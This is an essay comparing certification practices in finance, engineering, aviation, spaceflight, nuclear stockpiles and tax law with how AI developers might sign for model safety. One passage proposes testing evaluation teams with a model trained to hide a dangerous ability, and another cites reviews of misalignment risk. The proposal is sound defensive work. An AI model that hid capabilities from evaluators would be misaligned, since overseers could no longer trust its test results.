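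"Reasonable possibility" is the most useful of the four phrases for AI. A company has a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement could occur without the company catching it in time, even if the weakness has not yet caused an error. American auditing standards count any likelihood more than remote as a reasonable possibility, but give no percentage. *The Widening Shortage of Accountants Has Begun Showing up in Financial Statements* describes companies that traced their material weaknesses partly to a lack of accounting staff. If management finds even one material weakness, it cannot call the controls effective.

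"Effective" is a yes-or-no judgment based on a decision rule, like a testing laboratory's pass mark. The rule sensibly requires management to report a flaw well before it is likely to do damage. The safety officer saw a 10% chance that her team's test requests differed from real ones in some way that mattered. She cannot record that doubt on a form where she only states whether the model is safe. If she instead had to report material weaknesses in the testing, she would almost certainly have to include it, since 10% is hard to call remote.

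### Managers who sign upwards

The Act requires signatures only from the top officers. Many companies also have the managers below them sign, a practice known as sub-certification. The head of a division signs a statement that the figures she sent to headquarters are right and that she has reported every problem she knows of. Her department heads may have signed similar statements for her, and the chief executive signs last, relying on all of them.

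This brings information to top executives, because a manager who might have kept quiet about a problem now has to report it or sign something false. Cohen, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *The effectiveness of SOX regulation*, interviewed 22 experienced directors of American companies. The directors thought the chief executive's certification had made people throughout the reporting hierarchy more diligent and more willing to take responsibility for their work. They also blamed the certification for some of the Act's high cost.

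Sub-certification can also spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels much of it. Suppose ten managers at an AI company each sign for one part of a release, and each is 99% sure that their part is sound. The chance that every part is sound could be as low as 90%, yet each manager has signed in good conscience and the chief executive has ten clean letters. The letters may also leave out problems that no single department is responsible for. For example, one manager may sign for the tests and another for the release, while nobody confirms that the company released the version it tested.

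Doubts tend to get lost as reports move up through a company. If a tester tells her manager that she is 90% confident and the manager ticks "yes", everyone above sees only the tick. A company can avoid this by having each manager list open doubts and their rough size. The person at the top can then add up the doubts, which ticks alone wouldn't allow.

### What the certifications told investors

In June 2002, shortly before the Act passed, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their recent accounts, in most cases by 14 August. If the certifications gave investors new information, share prices should have moved when the companies filed them.

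Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem tested this on 688 of the companies in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* They found no significant change in price, trading volume or volatility, either for companies that certified on time or for those that did not. Only a handful missed the deadline, and investors already knew that most of those were in trouble. Haslem told Florida State University's news service that the requirement "imposes cost, but there's not a lot of benefit" (Yeager, *FSU researcher*, 2007).

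Banks were an exception. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) examined the 42 bank holding companies under the order, all of which certified. On the day each one certified, its shares rose on average 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points more than the market's movement would predict. The gain was largest for banks that certified before the deadline. It also varied with features that make a bank hard for outsiders to assess, such as size and the amount of risky lending. *Taking the Oath*, another study of the order, also concluded that certification changed how investors responded to financial reports.

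AI developers resemble banks more than ordinary manufacturers in this respect, because outsiders can see little of what matters. Readers might therefore learn something from a first round of signed statements. Hirtle left open whether the effect would last once certification became routine. All of these studies measure only what investors learned from the signatures. An unchanged share price on the day of certification does not show whether the executive checked the accounts more carefully before signing.

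### What auditors and directors noticed

People who worked with the executives did notice them taking more care. In The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety*, law professor Cary Coglianese and law student Sierra Blazer cite a 2006 survey in which 68% of auditors said certification had improved the integrity of financial reporting. One auditor recalled how easily people used to say they had not been involved. A director said chief executives now wanted a good audit too.

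The survey is probably the one CFO magazine described, in which accounting professors interviewed 30 auditors at three of the four largest firms. If so, 68% means about 20 people, whose firms earned a good deal of new work from the Act. The auditors also reported that management still drove decisions to hire and fire them, although the Act had given that job to the board's audit committee. About half said that taking a dispute with management to the committee did not help resolve it.

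Coglianese and Blazer conclude that certification has succeeded in preventing fraud, but interviews cannot establish that. The directors in the study by Cohen and colleagues were less enthusiastic about some effects, and thought that audit committees and auditors had become formalistic in their accounting decisions, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits.

### Whether companies admitted their weaknesses

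A better test is whether companies reported flaws in their controls before those flaws caused trouble. When a company discovers a significant error in accounts it has already published, it issues a corrected version, called a restatement. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied companies whose restatements stemmed from weak controls, checking the control reports that had accompanied the false accounts. Since every company in the sample had a weakness, an honest and competent report would have disclosed it.

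Only 32.4% of the companies had reported a weakness in their controls, and the share fell over time. The rest had reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. Large companies, companies that needed to raise money and clients of the biggest audit firms were less likely to report a weakness. Companies that had recently changed their auditor or their management were more likely to report one. This suggests that incentives mattered as well as skill, because a new chief executive can blame the old one for a weakness.

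Rice, Weber and Wu then studied what happened to companies that had reported material weaknesses. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* summarises their study of 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness before restating. The other 525 had not, although 314 of those acknowledged one once they restated.

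The companies that had warned investors fared worse than those that had not. The SEC was about 6% more likely to take action against them, and shareholders were 5% to 10% more likely to bring a class action. Their top managers were 15% to 26% more likely to lose or leave their jobs. These figures allow for the size of the error, how long it lasted and how far the share price fell. The result held even where there was evidence that the company had misstated its accounts on purpose. Rice and colleagues think this is because an executive who has reported a weakness can no longer claim ignorance of it.

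Both studies include only companies that later restated their accounts, so they exclude any that admitted a weakness, repaired it and never published false accounts. The law would have done the most good at those companies, and there is some evidence that they exist. Cunningham cites a study of 733 companies that reported material weaknesses up to 2006, in which 59% had fixed them within a year, though 30% were still reporting the same weakness three years later. Another study found that companies just above the size at which the auditor must attest made less use of the accounting adjustments with which managers can flatter profits than companies just below it.

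However, the reports have not become much better at giving early warning of problems. Mayer Brown's *CAQ Report on Financial Statement Restatement Trends* (2024) describes a study by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. The study counted 5,793 restatements between 2013 and 2022, and in 1,352 of them readers could no longer rely on the original accounts. According to Cunningham's account of the same study, only 8% to 26% of the control reports issued before a major restatement mentioned the relevant problem, compared with 50% to 60% of those issued afterward.

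### The HealthSouth trial

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face a criminal trial for false certification under the Act. HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of his former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and several testified that he had known of it. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in June 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him on every count.

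Four years later, a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. The jury's acquittal shows how hard it is to prove what an executive knew, even when five close colleagues have confessed, though one verdict is little evidence of how well a law deters people in general. A law journal comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002*, argued for making reckless certification a crime as well.

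Prosecuting an AI executive for false certification would be even harder. HealthSouth's books at least contained false entries, but a prosecutor who charged someone with falsely certifying that a model's risk was low would first have to show what the risk had been.

### Proposals to copy the Act

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Coglianese and Blazer proposed that the chief executives of aircraft makers certify both the safety of their aircraft and their companies' systems for controlling safety. Boeing's chief executive already certified the company's accounts, while only lower-level engineers and managers took part in certifying the aircraft. Coglianese and Blazer expected critics to object that a chief executive has neither the time nor the expertise to review hundreds of technical tests. They answered that no chief executive checks every bookkeeping entry either.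 Chief executives can choose capable people, oversee the controls and set the tone.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes a similar law for AI developers, with personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It compares the AI industry to corporate accounting before 2002, when companies knew far more than outsiders, reported on their own performance and had reasons to make it look good. The comparison of incentives is persuasive, but the Act was able to build on things that AI safety does not yet have.

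A financial report covers a past period, and accountants prepare it under standards they have all studied. When it is wrong, someone often finds out. Cunningham counts 479 restatements in 2024. A model's risk, however, lies mostly in the future, developers have no agreed way to measure it, and there is no equivalent of a restatement.

Financial accounts also contain forecasts. A bank's chief executive certifies accounts that depend on an estimate of how many borrowers will fail to repay. But the bank can base that estimate on thousands of loans and decades of records, then check it against the next year's defaults. A developer has no such check on its estimate of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon.

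Coglianese and Blazer's answer to the expertise objection therefore supports only half of their proposal when applied to AI. A chief executive who has chosen good people and overseen the controls has sound grounds to certify the controls. But if those people can reach only 90% confidence about the model, the chief executive has no grounds to be any surer. Adding "based on my knowledge" would make a certificate about the model's safety easy to sign but nearly meaningless, because a signer who knows little about the risk can truthfully say that she knows of none.

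### What an AI executive could sign

The case for borrowing clauses 4 and 5 is much stronger. A chief executive could certify that the company has procedures for bringing alarming test results to her, that she has evaluated those procedures recently, and that she has told the outside auditor and the board about every serious gap in them. These statements concern conduct, and an investigator with access to emails and test logs could check them.

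Among the AI rules, the yearly certification in the March 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 came closest to section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley, and the outside audit in the July text of the FRONTIER Act resembles section 404(b). But no executive would sign anything under the FRONTIER Act, so managers wouldn't face the pressure that a required signature creates to report problems to the executive before she signs.

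Cost is a weaker objection for AI developers than it was for small public companies. The SEC estimated that certification itself would add five hours to a foreign company's work on each annual report. The expense comes from the controls that support certification. Cunningham puts the recent average for compliance with the Act at $1.6 million and 11,800 hours a year. That dollar amount is about 0.3% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue.

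Cunningham's more serious complaint is that companies come to design controls to be easy for auditors to test, whether or not they work well. An AI company could do the same, because documenting that three people approved a test plan is much easier than documenting that the plan would have caught a dangerous model. One remedy is to test the controls themselves. The company could secretly give its evaluation team a model it has trained to hide a dangerous ability, then record whether the team finds the ability and whether the news reaches the chief executive.

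The findings of Rice and colleagues on penalties are the hardest to answer. Financial regulators can use hundreds of restatements a year to identify companies that didn't disclose problems, yet the companies that did disclose them were still penalized more. An AI developer that hides a gap in its testing is less likely to be caught than those companies are. If it reports the gap, it creates a document that future plaintiffs can use to prove it knew. If lawmakers copied the certification without changing those incentives, the most candid developers would run the greatest legal risk.

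## How engineers sign for systems they cannot fully test

Executives certify mainly what their companies have done, but engineers also have to sign for how something will behave in conditions that nobody can fully test. They cannot load a finished bridge until it collapses, or fly a new airliner for a billion hours before selling it. Different branches of engineering handle the remaining uncertainty in different ways, some of which have failed badly.

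### The engineer's seal

California's *Business and Professions Code section 6735* requires a licensed civil engineer to prepare the plans for a bridge or have "responsible charge" of them, which means directing the work and applying her own judgement to it. She may not seal someone else's finished drawings after only a brief review. She signs, seals and dates plans for construction. Unfinished documents must carry a label such as "preliminary" or "not for construction", which warns readers not to rely on them yet.

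An engineer who seals a bridge design is responsible for meeting the standard of care, which is the skill and care that competent engineers ordinarily use in similar work. She does not guarantee that the bridge will stand. If it sinks because of a cavity that no competent survey would have found, she has not been negligent.

Banks and building owners often ask an engineer to "certify" that a building meets every code. Insurers and professional bodies advise engineers to avoid the word. An engineer's liability insurance normally covers negligence but not guarantees, and a court might read "I certify" as a guarantee. If the building violated a code through no fault of hers, she could owe damages that her insurer would refuse to pay.

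Some states have changed what "certify" means. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 6735.5*, an engineer who certifies something expresses a "professional opinion" about the facts or findings and gives no warranty or guarantee. The rule dates from 1986. The Arizona Legislature's *32-151. Certify; certification* applies the same definition to firms as well as individuals. California's version for architects, *Business and Professions Code section 5536.26*, adds that the rule leaves the standard of care unchanged, so a careless architect is still liable.

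These laws let an engineer who is 95% sure sign honestly, but her readers learn only that a qualified person directed the work and thinks it is sound. That assurance is very useful for a bridge, because building codes include generous safety margins and engineers know from long experience how well those margins work. An AI safety officer has no such codes and usually no licence. The state laws on "certify" would not cover her, so a court could give the word its everyday meaning.

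### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

American and European regulators require any failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable". They interpret this as about one in a billion per flight hour, a figure they derived from accident records and one large assumption:

1. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. About one in ten of these came from faults in the aircraft's own systems. A new design should therefore suffer such an accident no more than once in ten million hours.
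3. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally among them.

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The 100 was a convenient round number, so the standard looks more exact than it is. Manufacturers cannot confirm such a rate by testing, for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini gave, so they rely on design rules and analysis. One rule forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Another requires the structure to carry one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service.

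Engineers trace each possible catastrophe back to combinations of smaller failures whose rates they know. If a catastrophe requires two sensors to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance is one in ten billion per hour. This holds only if the sensors fail independently, and ice could block both at once.

Software has no comparable table of failure rates. Manufacturers instead follow the DO-178C standard, which requires more thorough development and checking when a fault would have worse consequences. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recommend it as a model for AI because it requires developers to document the software throughout its life, so that regulators can audit the work. A developer can truthfully sign that it met the standard, but that only describes how it developed and checked the software. Nobody has verified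 that meeting the standard produces a failure rate of one in a billion.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

The 737 MAX met this system's requirements on paper, yet two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly.

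Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds. Under that rating, neither the one-in-a-billion standard nor the rule against single failures applied, so MCAS could rely on one sensor. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation, with catastrophic results. Boeing employees authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of this and did not report it. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful late in development, and key FAA engineers did not hear of the change.

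The strict number did no good here because a judgement about human reaction times kept anyone from applying it. AI safety frameworks have the same weakness, because one mistaken finding that a model is below a capability threshold can defeat all the careful steps that come later in the framework.

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet, if not fixed, would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. But an airliner's certificate is not permanent. Regulators grounded the fleet after the second crash, and the FAA let it fly again only in late 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors.

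### What NASA's managers believed about the Space Shuttle

Before each Space Shuttle launch, NASA's managers and contractors had to certify that their parts were ready. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in cold weather because the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints might not seal. Their managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a vice-president signed it. The officials who made the final decision did not learn of the engineers' objection. The Shuttle Challenger broke apart the next day, and all seven people aboard died.

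The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

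The managers had little evidence for their figure. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. NASA officials objected that those rockets were unmanned. For a manned vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

The engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made an estimate from the test record, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that at least one new fault would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission needs about 500 seconds from each engine, so this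 comes to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the risk from faults that NASA knew about but had not fixed.

The Shuttle's full record allows a rough check. It flew 135 times, and NASA lost an orbiter on two of those flights. If the true chance of losing an orbiter had been 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

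Feynman also found that NASA's requirements for certifying a flight gradually became less strict. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it has not collapsed.

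NASA treated cracked turbine blades in the main engines in a similar way. Under the original rule, based on FAA practice, two sample engines had to run for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. After cracks appeared at 1,375 seconds, NASA made that time the limit, which removed the factor of two. Then it argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had failed. Each change had a plausible reason, and Feynman accepted that the last argument might be correct.

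This matters for AI frameworks, which also change while models are in development. Anthropic's redefinitions of its automated research threshold may well be improvements. Readers could judge them better if the company also stated, with each change, whether its current models would have crossed the old threshold.

Feynman praised one part of the programme, the separate team that checked the flight software. The team tested each version as a hostile customer would. In all the years of programming it had found an unexpected error only about six times, and each time the developers studied how the error had got in. They judged the software only by how it did in those tests. Feynman saw no gradual loosening of standards there, though managers had suggested cutting the tests to save money.

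### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot pipe. BAE Systems had produced a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. According to the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*, the work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000.

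Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes its verdict that the actual safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. But the Nimrod had no equipment for refuelling in the air until 1982, so much of that record came from flights without the equipment that probably destroyed XV230.

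The case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that one adviser signed off BAE Systems' reports, or approved their signing off, without having read them. A second signature like this is worse than none because readers assume that someone checked. In a later speech (Judiciary UK, *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*), Haddon-Cave also mentioned budget cuts and reorganisations that had distracted the ministry. Many of his 84 recommendations were about clarifying who was responsible for what and simplifying procedures.

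Kierans and colleagues describe something similar in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident, where researchers found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. AI developers have no 30-year record to make them complacent, but the fact that their last model caused no disaster can have the same effect.

### Letters about untested warheads

The United States held its 1,030th and last nuclear test in September 1992. Its warheads are decades old, and their materials change with age. The directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) must still assess every year whether the weapons they are responsible for remain safe and reliable. In 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) found it unclear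 whether he meant explosions. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that full tests would encourage other countries to resume theirs and catch up.

*Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains where the evidence comes from. The laboratories take apart randomly chosen weapons, and the military flies mock ones. Scientists simulate explosions on computers and compare the results with records of past tests. Then, for each critical step in a detonation, they compare the margin (how far the weapon is from the point of failure) with the uncertainty about that margin.

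A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, gives the example of a detonator:

| Quantity | Best estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage the detonator needs | 100 volts | 5 volts |
| Voltage the firing system supplies | 150 volts | 10 volts |
| Margin | 50 volts | 15 volts |

Dividing the margin by the uncertainty gives 50/15, or about 3.3. Even in the worst case, the detonator needs 105 volts and receives 140. If the engineers knew the required voltage only to within 45 volts, the margin would still be 50, but the uncertainty would rise to 55 and the ratio would fall below 1. The director could then no longer count on the detonator to fire, even though the best estimate of the required voltage had not changed.

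This method makes doubt visible where it matters, but a ratio of 3.3 is not a probability. In complicated systems, the total uncertainty may not be a simple sum of the individual uncertainties. The National Academies also found that the laboratories had not identified all the critical steps and their margins, and past tests rarely took place close to the point of failure. One senior manager at Sandia told the National Academies committee that measuring uncertainty was still a goal and not a reality. Sandia's managers nevertheless credited the method with helping them move away from simple pass-or-fail judgements.

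### How the letters record disagreement

The nuclear assessment handles dissent better than the other practices. Each director must set up a "red team" that includes experts from the other two laboratories. Red teams can interview staff without telling management first, according to GAO, and some members have already retired, so they have less to lose by dissenting. Their main weakness is that they have no budget for their own experiments. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows but does not require the government to appoint other teams that do run experiments.

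The director's report has to summarise the red team's findings and discuss them. It must also cover:

- whether an underground test is necessary to settle any problem, and why nothing else would do
- which tests would be useful even though they are not necessary
- anything that made it harder for the director to assess the weapons accurately

An AI developer could answer all three questions about its own evaluations. The second answer would be especially informative, because if the developer names the experiment it would most like to run, readers learn where its evidence is weakest.

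The secretaries of energy and defence must forward each report to the president "without change", though they can add comments. Wallace (2018), then director of Los Alamos, confirms in *Developing the Annual Assessment* that nobody can alter the letter once the laboratory has issued it. The president must send the reports to Congress by 15 March. If the president misses that deadline, the directors must brief the defence committees by the end of March.

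The general or admiral in charge of nuclear forces writes a separate assessment and states whether confidence in each warhead's reliability has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Readers can find out when the assessments conflict. According to the summary of the 2005 cycle, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate, and the laboratory directors disagreed with the military commander about the long-term need for tests. By contrast, at Thiokol in 1986, a single signature hid the engineers' objection.

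The letters have grown along with the science behind them. Mason (2021) recalls in *The state of the nuclear stockpile* that early ones ran to only a few pages, and several were unclassified. The law now requires the submissions to be classified, so the public cannot read them. Nobody has checked the directors' confidence against an explosion since 1992, so they could be consistently too sure or too cautious and nobody could tell from the record. The laboratories also depend on government money for this work, and the agency in charge has had to remind them not to use their technical reports to lobby for new facilities.

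### Which of these conditions AI can meet

The better signatures share four features that help a reader decide how far to rely on them.

| Feature | Engineer's seal | Airliner certificate | Stockpile letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated operating range | The loads and site in the plans | Limits on weight, speed and altitude | The required yield and the conditions a weapon will meet |
| Personal competence | A licensed engineer who directed the work | Specialists at the manufacturer and the regulator | The head of the laboratory responsible for the weapon |
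| Independent review | Local building officials check the plans | The regulator, partly through the manufacturer's staff | A red team with experts from other laboratories |
| Expiry | None, but a new design needs a new seal | None, but the regulator can ground the aircraft | One year |

The seal and the certificate show that a signature can be useful without a fixed expiry date, as long as something requires a later review. The stockpile letter takes this furthest. According to GAO, a warhead's original certification stays valid until the warhead is decertified or retired, while the annual letter reports whether it still meets the same standard. An AI company could do the same by issuing one statement at release and regular statements afterwards on whether the first still holds.

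AI developers could copy independent review and expiry dates fairly quickly. A competence requirement is harder to copy, because no licence exists for judging whether a model is dangerous. A stated operating range is harder still, because people can type anything into a chatbot, whereas pilots stay within an airliner's weight limit.

The biggest gap is that AI has no long record of failures. Aviation regulators could start from decades of accidents, and warhead designers from 1,030 test explosions. AI fortunately has no comparable history of catastrophes, but smaller failures can fill part of the gap. Feynman pointed out that if a rocket's risk is not tiny, troubles and near misses will appear within a reasonable number of flights. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face are useful in the same way, if companies record them and don't treat having survived them as proof of safety.

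AI also lacks stable designs. The annual stockpile assessment takes about 14 months, which works because a warhead ages slowly. OpenAI released the successor to Astra after about eleven weeks, while the Shuttle's computers had kept the same hardware for about fifteen years. Aircraft engineers also test the materials first, then the parts, then the whole engine, so they usually understand why something failed. A developer cannot assemble a neural network from parts with known limits, and much of what it learned about one model may not carry over to the next.

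Developers could start comparing margins with uncertainties now, because doing so requires neither a long record nor a stable design. For example, Astra scored 0.528 on OpenAI's virus-shell test against a cut-off of 0.600, a margin of 0.072. Suppose, using invented figures, that better prompting could have raised the score by 0.03 and that some of the experts OpenAI consulted would have put the cut-off 0.08 lower. The uncertainty would then be 0.11, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty about 0.65. A weapons laboratory would not rely on a part with that ratio. OpenAI may have had good reason to think the real uncertainty was much smaller, but without its estimate, readers cannot tell whether a margin of 0.072 is large enough.

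## Words and numbers for degrees of confidence

A signing officer needs measurements to compare a margin with its uncertainty. For much of a safety case she has only her judgement, and she needs a way to write down how confident she is in it. American tax lawyers have put their degree of confidence in writing for decades.

### Tax opinions

In a tax opinion, a lawyer or accountant tells a client how likely a position on a tax return is to survive a challenge by the Internal Revenue Service. The conclusion uses one of a few set phrases, and UNC Tax Summit's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022) lists five.

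| Phrase | Rough chance of winning | Effect for someone who prepares the return |
|---|---|---|
| Will | Almost certain | More than the penalty rules require |
| Should | About 60% | More than the penalty rules require |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Avoids a penalty even if the position involves a tax shelter |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | Avoids a penalty on an ordinary position |
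| Reasonable basis | 10% to 33% | Avoids a penalty on an ordinary position only if the return discloses it |

Most of these percentages come from a law firm's guide, Wood LLP's *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable*, and the legal effects come from *The Tax Adviser*. A lawyer can honestly sign a "substantial authority" opinion for a position she expects to lose. Readers need to know the scale, because someone who hears only "we have a tax opinion" will probably assume the lawyer thinks the client is right.

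The system's best feature is that a less confident signer has to disclose more. A preparer who is 40% confident in a position doesn't have to flag it to the IRS, but one who is only 20% confident must disclose it on the return. AI regulators could copy this by letting a developer that is 99% sure of a safety claim publish a short statement and requiring one that is 80% sure to publish its doubts as well.

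Sources disagree on the percentages. *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* puts a reasonable basis at 10% to 20%. Wood LLP's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before* puts it at 20% or 25%, although the same firm's other guide puts it at one in three. "Should" has no direct basis in the tax code, according to Smith's *Tax opinion confidence levels*, and some practitioners would put it nearer 75% than 60%. "More likely than not" has stayed stable because the words themselves mean a likelihood above 50%, which is how a Treasury rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), defined the phrase.

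The scale also has few steps at the high end, where AI developers would need them most. Officers who are 70% and 90% confident would both fall between "should" and "will". This is acceptable in tax law because the penalty rules depend on differences lower on the scale. When the risk is a biological attack, the difference between 90% and 99.9% matters far more than the difference between 20% and 40%.

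Clients have a reason to want a strong tax opinion even when their position doesn't merit one. To avoid some penalties, a taxpayer must reasonably believe that their position is more likely than not to succeed, and relying in good faith on an adviser who clearly says so is enough. UNC Tax Summit's list of reasons for buying an opinion includes defence against penalties and "a version of insurance". Wood LLP's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* observes that no client is likely to be as happy with a "reasonable basis" opinion as with a "should" opinion.

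The worst abuses came during the tax shelter boom around 2000. In August 2005, the accounting firm KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million over shelters that had generated at least $11 billion in false tax losses. Clients had received letters stating that the losses would more likely than not survive a challenge. The letters were based on the false assumption that the clients had entered the deals to make an ordinary profit.

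That trick works because a tax opinion sets out its facts and assumptions before it analyses the law. The phrase at the end gives the chance of winning *if those facts are true*. An AI developer with serious doubts about its tests could do the same by writing "very likely safe, assuming that our tests resemble real use". A signer's stated confidence therefore needs to cover the assumptions too. Raising the required level would not help much. *Tax Shelter Opinion Letters* (2003) describes a bill that would have required return preparers to reasonably believe that a position was more likely than not correct, but the KPMG letters already claimed that much.

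### Auditors' opinions

Auditors express doubt by choosing among four opinions. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means that the accounts are fair in all material respects. The choice among the other three depends on the kind of problem and how much of the accounts it affects.

| What went wrong | Confined to part of the accounts | Spread throughout the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a material error | Qualified: fair "except for" this | Adverse: not fair |
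| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified: fair "except for" what this might affect | Disclaimer: no opinion |

When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a capability, readers cannot tell whether it found worrying evidence or had too little evidence to judge. Financial auditors separate these cases by issuing an adverse opinion when the accounts are materially misstated and a disclaimer when they cannot get enough evidence to form an opinion. American securities regulators generally will not accept a public company's annual accounts with a disclaimer, so managers have a strong reason to find the missing records.

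Auditors also distinguish two levels of assurance, and neither has an official percentage. For reasonable assurance, they test records and controls until they can write that the accounts are fair. For limited assurance, they mostly question managers and look for odd patterns in the figures, then write that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. That statement would be true even if the auditor had barely looked, so it is useful only to readers who know what a limited review involves. An AI developer's statement that "our tests found no sign that the model can help build a weapon" has the same weakness.

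Some outside reviews of AI companies resemble limited assurance. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and explain that it relied solely on the company's own report. Readers can use that disclosure to decide how much to discount the result.

In its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Auditors have no standard opinion for that combination. METR based its agreement partly on its own tests and on months of public use without reports of such automation. It could reach both conclusions because it graded the company's reasoning, its information and the truth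 of its claims separately. Anyone who reviews a safety statement could do the same, which would make it harder for a developer to present agreement with its conclusion as praise for its evidence.

### Two reforms that added another answer

Until 2023, banks, insurers and other firms licensed by New York's Department of Financial Services had to certify each year that they complied with its cybersecurity rules. A firm with a known gap had no suitable form to file, so it could either certify falsely or miss the deadline. New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) added a second form. By 15 April each year, a firm must now file one of two statements:

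- a certification that it materially complied, backed by enough documentation to demonstrate this
- an acknowledgement that it did not, which identifies the sections it failed to meet, describes the gap and gives a timetable for fixing it

According to *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, a summary for members of the insurance agents' association Big I New York, a firm's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security sign whichever form the firm files. The firm must also keep the supporting documents for five years.

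Few firms will file the acknowledgement merely for convenience, because the executive must admit a breach to the regulator that can punish it, and filing gives no immunity. The danger is that firms with real gaps will avoid filing, as most companies with weak financial controls avoided reporting them under Sarbanes-Oxley.

The American rule on conflict minerals had the opposite problem. Companies must investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profit from mining. At first, a company could describe a product as "DRC conflict free", as not found to be conflict free or, for a transitional period, as "DRC conflict undeterminable". Only the first two labels required an independent audit. After an appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government could not force companies to call their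 products "not found to be" conflict free, the SEC stopped requiring any of the labels. Companies can still report that they could not determine where their minerals came from.

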